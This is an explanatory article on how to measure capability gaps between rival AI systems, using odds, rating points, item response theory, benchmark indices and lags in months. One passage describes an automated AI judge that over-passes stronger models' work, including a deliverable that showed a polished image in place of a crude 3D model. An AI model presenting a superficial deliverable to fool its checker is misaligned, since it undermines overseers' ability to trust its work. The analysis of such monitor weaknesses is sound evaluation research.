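# Measuring the capability gap between rival AI systems

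## What a capability gap is and why a single score does not show it

A capability gap is the difference in capability between two named AI systems, or two groups of systems, on a stated scale and under stated conditions. Most published test results measure absolute capability instead. A laboratory gives a model a fixed set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and reports the percentage it completes successfully, which shows how well the model does on those tasks regardless of what any other system can do. But many decisions depend on the gap, because the system has a rival. It may compete with another developer's model, defend a network that somebody else's model is attacking, or check the work of a stronger model.

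### One test, two readings

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains both quantities. It includes 240 freelance projects, among them architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analyses, along with the professional's finished work for each. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software and work through many steps on its own, receives the client's brief and files and produces a deliverable. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%.

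Thirteen months later, the top score was 41.3%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the benchmark table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Of two other current models in the same table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra, from its competitor OpenAI, scored 20.8%.

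The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is a change in absolute capability, and it would be the same if Anthropic had no competitors. The difference between 41.3% and 20.8% is a capability gap. The leader's score alone doesn't show this gap, because the nearest rival could just as well have scored 40% or 4%.

### From percentages to odds and rating points

The simplest way to state the gap is to subtract one score from the other. With the OpenAI figure rounded to 21%, Fable 5.2 is about 20 percentage points ahead. Dividing the scores instead shows that Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects. Both measures are easy to understand but misleading near the ends of the scale. Moving from 50% to 51% is a small change, while moving from 98% to 99% halves a model's failures, but subtraction gives one point for both. The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Fable 5.2 succeeds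 2.0 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra fails only 1.35 times as often as Fable 5.2.

Odds remove that ambiguity. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. For Fable 5.2 the odds are 0.413 ÷ 0.587, or 0.704. For GPT-6 Astra they are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266. Fable 5.2's odds of completing a project are therefore about 2.6 times GPT-6 Astra's, and comparing the odds of failure gives the same factor.

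Rating points express the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. The convention comes from the Elo system in chess, where a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds of A ÷ odds of B)

The logarithm of 2.65 is 0.42, so Fable 5.2 leads by about 170 points. Gaps on a logarithmic scale add up, so if A is 170 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A is 270 above C. The formula can also be reversed to convert a 170-point lead into an expected win rate of 73% in a direct contest.

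That last step assumes that two systems' results against a common standard (here, the human professional's work) predict how they would compare with each other, which is only roughly true. Mazeika and colleagues also ran direct comparisons, in which evaluators saw two AI deliverables for the same project and judged which came closer to completing it. They converted these judgements into ratings, with the human baseline fixed at 1,000. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an automation rate of 2.1%, but Grok 4 was rated 468 and Sonnet 4.5 was rated 441. ChatGPT agent was rated 454, above Sonnet 4.5, despite an automation rate of only 1.3%. Direct comparison captures partial progress on projects that neither system finished, which in 2025 were nearly all of them.

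One measure can also show a gap widening while another shows it narrowing. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, published an earlier round of results in July 2026. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in that round and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. These figures compare with those in the November table as follows.

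| Anthropic's leading model against OpenAI's | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rates | 15.8% and 6.3% | 41.3% and 20.8% |
| Difference, percentage points | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| Ratio of successes | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of odds | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Rating points | 178 | 171 |

The gap doubled in four months when measured by subtraction, shrank when measured by the ratio of successes, and hardly moved in rating points. OpenAI's July figure is based on only 15 projects, so a change of seven rating points is well within the noise. The best measure depends on the use. An employer who wants finished projects has good reason to subtract, since the difference is the number of extra jobs done per hundred. Odds are the better guide to whether OpenAI is falling further behind in skill, because both models were so near the bottom of the scale in July that a difference of 20 percentage points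 was not possible.

### Three pairings

The comparison so far is between developers. Countries can be compared in the same way, using each country's best model. Such comparisons often refer to the frontier, which is the best capability that any released system has shown at a given date, and to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model, which analysts often restate as a lag in months, helps indicate how soon everyone, including people no company would accept as customers, can run what only a few firms offer today. A company considers gaps like this when deciding whether to risk a slower and more careful release, as does a government weighing limits on chip exports. Some policies make sense only for whoever is ahead. An absolute score is a poor basis for these choices because the rival may have improved just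 as much over the same months.

The gap between an attacker and a defender is harder to measure because the two sides do different things. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing (turning a software flaw into a working break-in), where an earlier model had scored 78.5%. It adds that the same ability can help defenders find and patch weaknesses, and that it calls for stronger safeguards. The higher score doesn't show whether networks have become safer or less safe, because both sides can use the model.

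A developer with such a model has to decide who gets it first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than the general public. The paper acknowledges that offensive and defensive abilities overlap heavily. For example, a tool that automatically tests a network for weaknesses is useful to both the network's owner and an intruder. Whether to release it depends on which of them gains more.

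Strategists describe the gap between attackers and defenders as the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as the comparative investment that each side needs in order to win. By that definition, two sides with equally capable models can still have a large gap between them, because one may need to invest far more than the other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that offence and defence need not share a performance scale. One model may be slightly better at discovering flaws and another at writing patches, and the outcome depends on how the two abilities interact. The measured gap also depends on what counts as a successful defence. In live contests between AI agents, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence once defenders also had to keep their services running. Even when both sides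 have access to the same tools, they may not use them equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because they lack standard ways to assure the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not face.

The remaining pairing is between an AI overseer and the system it oversees. As AI systems do more work than people can check, developers use other AI systems to check it, and someone has to decide how far to rely on the checker. The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem with the Remote Labor Index. Human grading is slow and expensive, so the center built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center tuned the judge on four older systems until its overall pass rate matched the human graders' rate of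 about 3%. When applied to two newer models, the same judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

The judge had not changed, but its error grew from nothing to a factor of two or three as the systems it graded improved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch that, a judge must open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and today's agents operate such software badly, whether as workers or as judges. The judge's accuracy when it was tuned therefore did not predict its accuracy on stronger workers. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is enough for tracking progress but not for deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

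### What a gap number leaves out

Two systems with no gap between them can have any level of ability. In 2025, Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on five projects out of 240, and no client would have hired either. A lead over rivals doesn't prove competence either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own capability index.

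The opposite case, in which two systems are both dangerous but the gap between them is zero, matters more for safety. Anthropic blocks or limits some of what Fable 5.2 can do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, citing the risk that people could use these abilities for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build bioweapons. That reason would be just as strong if every competitor had an equally capable model. Developers and regulators therefore need absolute thresholds, which are fixed levels of ability at which precautions begin regardless of what anyone else has built. Measuring the gap complements these thresholds but cannot replace them.

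### Five choices behind every gap

Anyone who measures a capability gap has to decide which systems to compare, in what contest, on what scale, and with what resources, and what the result should predict. Published comparisons often leave one or more of these choices unstated, and each can change the measured gap.

A capability gap depends on which version of each system is compared, and when. Safeguards in Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one widely used index. Some evaluators wanted to score Fable 5 alone, while others scored the product as customers would use it, including the substitutions, so the same name referred to two different systems. OpenAI released a stronger model (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) eight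 days after Anthropic published its November table, so the table's gap to OpenAI was soon a gap to a superseded product.

The choice of test can change which system is ahead. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the same firm's test of interactive 3D scenes, which human graders rate, Astra leads by 1318 to 1271, as *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. Sometimes the systems have not been tested on the same tasks. Anthropic's table lists scores on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench of 76.3% for its own Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure a capability gap.

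The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in the same table, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when scored with a marking rubric, but trails it by 1785 to 1800 in Elo ratings. Statisticians can place two systems on one scale even if they have never taken the same tests, using item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

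Resources cover time, money and computing effort. The first agents on the Remote Labor Index could spend at most $30 per task, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, and $150 for Fable 5, whose higher prices would otherwise have cut too many projects short. It had also added better software around the models and a second agent to criticise each draft. Some of the climb from 2.5% therefore came from changes in the test conditions, and some of July's lead may come from the larger budget. Cost can also be the main point of a comparison. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the gap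 would be much larger than 5.5 points.

The choice that measurers most often leave open is what the score should forecast. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require client contact or teamwork, so a 170-point lead on their index is weak evidence about who would do better on those projects. Forecasts of who will lead in the future are even less reliable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the capabilities of attacker and defender as both growing with investment and with better models. In such a contest, today's gap is the starting point, and the two growth rates determine who is ahead later.

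## Putting two systems on one scale

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were both tested on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 leads by about 170 points. Many pairs of models have no test in common because developers publish scores on different benchmarks, older benchmarks become too easy to separate the leading models, and nobody runs the newest benchmarks on older models. School examiners have long had the same problem with pupils who sit different papers, and AI evaluators have borrowed their solution, item response theory (IRT).

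### From a table of results to one number

The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. A cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and stays empty if the model never attempted the question. The simplest form of IRT, the one-parameter model, gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty δ. It assumes that the chance p of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

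p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit of extra ability raises that to 73%, and two units to 88%.

A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the 1s and 0s in the table. It has to find both together, because a question counts as hard when able models fail it, and a model counts as able when it answers hard questions correctly. The calculation uses no human judgement of difficulty, which is probably an advantage because people and models seem to struggle with different things. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US standards agency, describes an analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The question writers' difficulty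 labels were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' answers.

The empty cells do no harm as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose model A took only test 1 and model B took only test 2. If model C took both, its scores show how much harder test 2 is, and the fit uses that difference to place A and B on the same scale.

Under this formula, the odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − δ). Dividing A's odds by B's cancels the difficulty δ and leaves e^(θA − θB), so the ratio of their odds is the same on every question. Rating points express the same advantage in different units, and one unit of θ is about 174 points.

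### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which is part of NIST, applied the one-parameter model to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, and published the results on 1 May 2026. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains:

- **Cyber:** CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.
- **Software engineering:** SWE-Bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real code, and PortBench, which asks the model to rewrite a program in another programming language.
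- **Natural sciences:** GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience.
- **Abstract reasoning:** ARC-AGI-2.
- **Mathematics:** three sets of competition problems.

Two of the nine tests were not public. CAISI built PortBench and has not released it, and it used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen. Developers cannot easily train a model on tasks they do not have, so these two tests help check whether familiarity raised scores on the others. CAISI also committed to the whole suite beforehand, so it could not choose tests based on their results.

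The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI weighted each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. Among the nine current benchmarks, the single cyber test therefore gets a fifth of the total weight, as much as all three mathematics competitions together. An evaluator who thought mathematics more important could defend other weights and would get a different gap.

CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini at 749. It concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report, using benchmarks it had selected, rated the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score before comparing the models, so the disagreement is much more likely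 to come from the choice of tests than from a faulty set-up.

GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro is 460 points, and 10^(460 ÷ 400) is about 14, so its odds of solving a given task are 14 times as high. What that means in practice depends on the task:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's expected chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

A customer with routine work would hardly notice the difference, but one whose tasks are at the limit of what V4 Pro can do would find GPT-5.5 far more useful. CAISI gives each of the two ratings a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 420 to 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds.

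### The same gap, benchmark by benchmark

If the one-parameter model were exactly right, GPT-5.5 would have the same advantage in odds on every question. The individual scores allow a rough check of this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, repeats most of them to one decimal place, which makes a difference near the top of the scale. On SMT 2025, for instance, the rounded scores of 99% and 96% give an odds ratio of 4.1, while the more exact ones give 3.4.

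| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 70.5% | 32% | 5.1 |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 78.0% | 43.8% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98.7% | 95.7% | 3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 95.5% | 90.4% | 2.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81.0% | 73.6% | 1.5 |
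| FrontierScience (science) | 79.0% | 73.5% | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97.1% | no finite value |

The ratios run from 1.0 to 5.1, all well below 14, at least partly because a benchmark score averages over tasks of different difficulty. For example, if the weaker model succeeds 99% of the time on the easy half of a benchmark and 10% of the time on the hard half, its score is 54.5%. A model with 14 times those odds on every task would succeed 99.9% and 61% of the time, for a score of 80.5%. The odds calculated from the two overall scores differ by a factor of only 3.4. The wider the spread of difficulty within a benchmark, the more its average score understates the gap on each task.

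Benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much performance varies from question to question. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems, on each of which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set consisted of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of questions about whether logical arguments were valid. Performance varied more on the table problems.

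Ceilings and chance also affect the measured gap. PUMaC has 55 problems, so a score of 96.4% means missing two. If those two are faulty, no model can show a lead over one with that score. On FrontierScience, the 5.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

NIST's document AI 800-3, which *New Report* introduces, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, which evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a larger margin of error because the test contains only a sample of that population. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim that one system is more capable than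 another is normally about the wider population, so it needs the larger margin. NIST shows that mixed models, which are closely related to IRT, can narrow that margin, but they require further assumptions about the data.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores close to GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but far below it on the private PortBench. Training on public test material would produce this pattern, but OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same scores as V4 Pro, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. Its odds ratios against GPT-5.5 are 1.6 and 5.1. Unless GPT-5.4 mini also benefited from such training, most of the contrast must come from PortBench being better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

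### A slope for each benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes an explicit allowance for such differences. Epoch AI gives each benchmark b a slope α as well as a difficulty D, and predicts the score of a model with capability C as

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The index uses each benchmark's average score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, uses averages because answers to individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. A benchmark's slope reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

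Epoch's example compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. The ten-point increase multiplies a model's odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. The change in odds for a given ECI gap therefore depends on the benchmark, whereas a given gap on CAISI's scale always changes the odds by the same factor.

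*Position* (2025) points out that two models with identical accuracy can receive different ability estimates if the questions they miss discriminate differently. Whether there is a gap between them then depends on the theory of capability behind the calculation, which evaluators seldom state.

Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. It includes a model if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end is weak evidence of how far above or below the benchmark the model is. The table of scores is still sparse. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the cells. Working from averages also makes the result depend on how benchmarks are divided, since splitting one into two similar halves would almost double its weight.

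The zero and the unit of such a scale are conventions. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so all the predicted scores stay the same. The predicted scores also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's higher number reflects the change of scale rather than a gain in capability. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and advises readers to compare models with one another.

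### Why a "2.7% gap" is hard to read

News reports on the contest between the United States and China tend to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap between the two countries' best models had "effectively closed", with the American model ahead by 2.7%. The digest attached to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the underlying score, reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 leaderboard points in March 2026 and led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%.

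The 2.7% is thus a percentage of a rating, and the lead comes to about 40 points. The same lead would be 8.6% if the leaderboard's founders had started their scale 1,000 points lower, and 1.6% if they had started it 1,000 points higher. If the leaderboard follows the chess convention, a 40-point lead means the higher-rated model is expected to win 56% of direct comparisons, which is a small lead. The percentage adds no information to that and could mislead readers into thinking that the Chinese model can do 97.3% of what the American one can.

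The problem is more obvious in CAISI's figures. Calculated the same way, GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro is 58%, but it would fall to 26% if CAISI added 1,000 points to every system's rating.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, publishes another series of gap estimates. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, and refers to rankings from the benchmark LiveBench. China Daily reports that the gap had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Neither article explains the calculation. The figure could be a difference in percentage points or a ratio of two scores, and it could compare one leading model from each country or an average of several.

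If the inputs are percentages of questions answered correctly, the scale at least has a true zero, but the percentage gap shrinks as both systems approach the top of the test. Suppose the leader's odds of answering correctly are always twice the follower's. When the follower scores 50%, the leader scores 67%, so the follower is 25% behind. When the follower scores 90%, the leader scores 95%, and the gap is only 5%. The fall from 15% to 3% during 2026 may well reflect real progress by Chinese developers, but it could also come partly from the test becoming too easy, and the published figures do not separate the two.

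### Does capability have a unit?

Subtracting ratings avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero, but it still assumes that 100 points represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any current measure has this property.

Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but on both scales the step from 20°C to 30°C is half the step from 100°C to 120°C. Lewis argues that the logistic curve determines the size of the steps in ECI. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it makes the move from 27% to 50% one unit of capability and the move from 50% to 88% two units. A curve of another shape would give different sizes, and the data barely favour one over the other. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared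 with 86.4% for the logistic curve. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters fairly little for the broad picture, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with simple ranks. He worries more about the benchmarks. People design new tests to separate the current leading models, so the scale changes along with the models it measures. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where recent models are strong. He admits that this evidence is far from conclusive. Still, adding a batch of hard coding tests will widen the measured lead of whichever developer is best at code.

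This is less of a problem for the one-parameter model, because its unit has a definite meaning. Each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Here Lewis objects that answering benchmark questions is not the same as capability. If one pupil gets six sums out of ten right and another gets four, the first has 2.25 times the odds of a correct answer, but nobody would call that pupil 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

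Epoch says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on its scale, though other things people care about need not rise at the same rate. This is hard to test, and the one informal test available went badly. On the original index, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many users had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that there was too little data on early models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled people's sense of progress. Lewis considers the result an artefact of the assumptions.

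The better defence of a common scale is that it predicts other measures. Ho and colleagues compared their scale with the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. A commenter on Lewis's post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, pointed out that different kinds of thermometer also disagree between their calibration points, and that engineers manage by checking whether their measurements predict the outcomes they need. Another commenter wrote that practically everyone who builds these metrics already agrees with Lewis.

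GPT-5.5 is well ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tasks, whatever the shape of the curve. Its estimated lead over Opus 4.6 (261 points) is larger than Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro (199 points), but that comparison might depend on the curve, and the margins of error are wide enough to cover the difference in any case.

### One number or several

A single rating also can't show that a model is ahead on some kinds of task and behind on others. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points higher than V4 Pro overall, and leads by 14 to 17 percentage points on the cyber, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests, but V4 Pro scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics competitions. Somebody who chose a mathematics tutor by overall rating would pick Opus 4.6, which on these results is at best equal to V4 Pro at mathematics.

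Ho and colleagues found the same thing among American developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

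Their case for keeping one number is that it works well on average. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, capability, difficulty and slope together explained 81% of the variation. That is a strong result, but it comes from a table that includes models from several years ago as well as those at the frontier. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) recalls an old finding from intelligence testing, that tests correlate when their range of difficulty produces enough variation among the people who take them. Between a 2023 model and a 2025 model, the difference in general capability outweighs everything else. Between two current rivals it may be very small, and then their specialities can decide which is ahead. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) list poor separation among the top models as a weakness of existing benchmarks,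 and the gaps between those models attract the most interest.

The modeller can instead fit several abilities for each AI system. Each benchmark then gets a weight for each ability, and the modeller must decide whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This approach can show that A leads in code while B leads in vision, but it needs much more data. When most scores are missing, quite different sets of abilities can fit the available scores equally well, and the modeller has to add assumptions to choose between them. Epoch takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside its general index. For most decisions about a rival, a few separate gaps are more useful than a single general one.

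### How far to trust the estimates

The formula's parameters are hard to estimate from AI results. Standard software is designed for the thousands of candidates a human examination may have, but a benchmark typically has many questions and few models. The models' abilities also often form clusters, because developers release them in families. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated results using realistic question difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, then checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle large benchmarks, but could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

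*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a fit with only 12 models, which the researchers repeated 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The estimated difficulties barely changed, which answers the worry that one odd model could distort the scale. The result is weaker evidence about the rankings that concern Jiang and colleagues. Also, 12 models from a few similar families could give consistent results and still be misleading as a group.

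CAISI's 35 models are a small set by the standards of human testing, so the warning applies to its ratings too. It matters less for the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, because both models took the same nine benchmarks. If the fit makes a question look harder than it is, both models get too much credit for it, and much of the error cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. The errors are less likely to cancel when two models have few tests in common. CAISI's preliminary estimate of the cyber ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, used a single benchmark of 41 exploit development tasks, while the other models' ratings drew on more tasks and more kinds of cyber skill. NIST therefore reports a wider margin of error for Kimi K3 than for any of the models beside it.

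## Turning a difference into months

A 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means little to most people who have to plan around it. CAISI also described the result as V4 Pro performing like an American model eight months older, which needs no explanation. Expressing a gap as time can avoid the dispute about whether capability has a unit, because an analyst only has to rank the models to find which of the leader's past models the follower now matches. But a lag in months depends on how fast the leader has been improving, as well as on how far apart the two systems are.

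### Looking back and looking ahead

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?*, a study from spring 2026, uses this pair to show that the same 4.3 months can be the answer to two different questions.

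The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. An observer in January 2025 can calculate it as soon as somebody tests the follower's new model. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. For an observer in September 2024, it is a forecast until the follower reaches that capability.

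Nearly all published lags measure how long it took to match a past model, but many decisions depend on how long it will take to match a current one. A bank that wants to repair its software before criminals can download a model that hacks as well as today's best needs to know when such a model will be available, not when last year's model was overtaken.

Averaging only the finished cases makes a recent gap look too small. Suppose a closed model passes ten score levels in April, and open-weight models have passed two of them by July. The two known lags are both under three months. The other eight will be longer, but nobody knows yet by how much, so the average leaves them out. The 2026 study avoids this bias by assigning each lag to the date when the open model closed it, so its results describe the past and not the current frontier.

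### Three ways to compute a lag

One method is to choose a series of score levels and, for each level, measure the time between the date the leader first reached it and the date the follower did. This gives a lag for each level, and the lags can be averaged or plotted over time. The method works only if somebody has tested all the important models, because a missing model can make either date wrong.

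Another method brackets the follower's model between the leader's models ranked next below and next above it in capability. The analyst measures the time from each of those two releases to the follower's release, and the true lag should lie between the two results. This method needs only the order of the models, but it gives a wide range when the leader releases models rarely.

The third method fits a trend line to each side's best models over time and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. Trend lines smooth out lucky releases and show whether the lag is growing, but they can hide a real change of pace. The measured lag also depends on the shape of the curve the analyst picks, so the dispute about units arises again.

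### Kimi K3 by every method

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated how far K3 was behind the US frontier on two indexes, by bracket and by trend line.

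On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was 37 days old and Opus 4.8 was 49 days old, which gives a bracket of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, scaling01 computed a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), which gives a bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

This example applies the stopwatch method to the scores Epoch AI had on file in September 2026, with a level at every whole ECI point. K3 was the first Chinese model to pass 154, 155, 156 and 157. GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 154 and 155 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex had passed 156 in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro had passed 157 in March. Counting each pair of models once, the lags are 7.1, 5.3 and 4.4 months.

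| Scale and method | Kimi K3's lag, in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, bracket | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, bracket | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, stopwatch | 4.4 to 7.1 (mean 5.6) |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, looking forward to Mythos Preview's level | about 11 |

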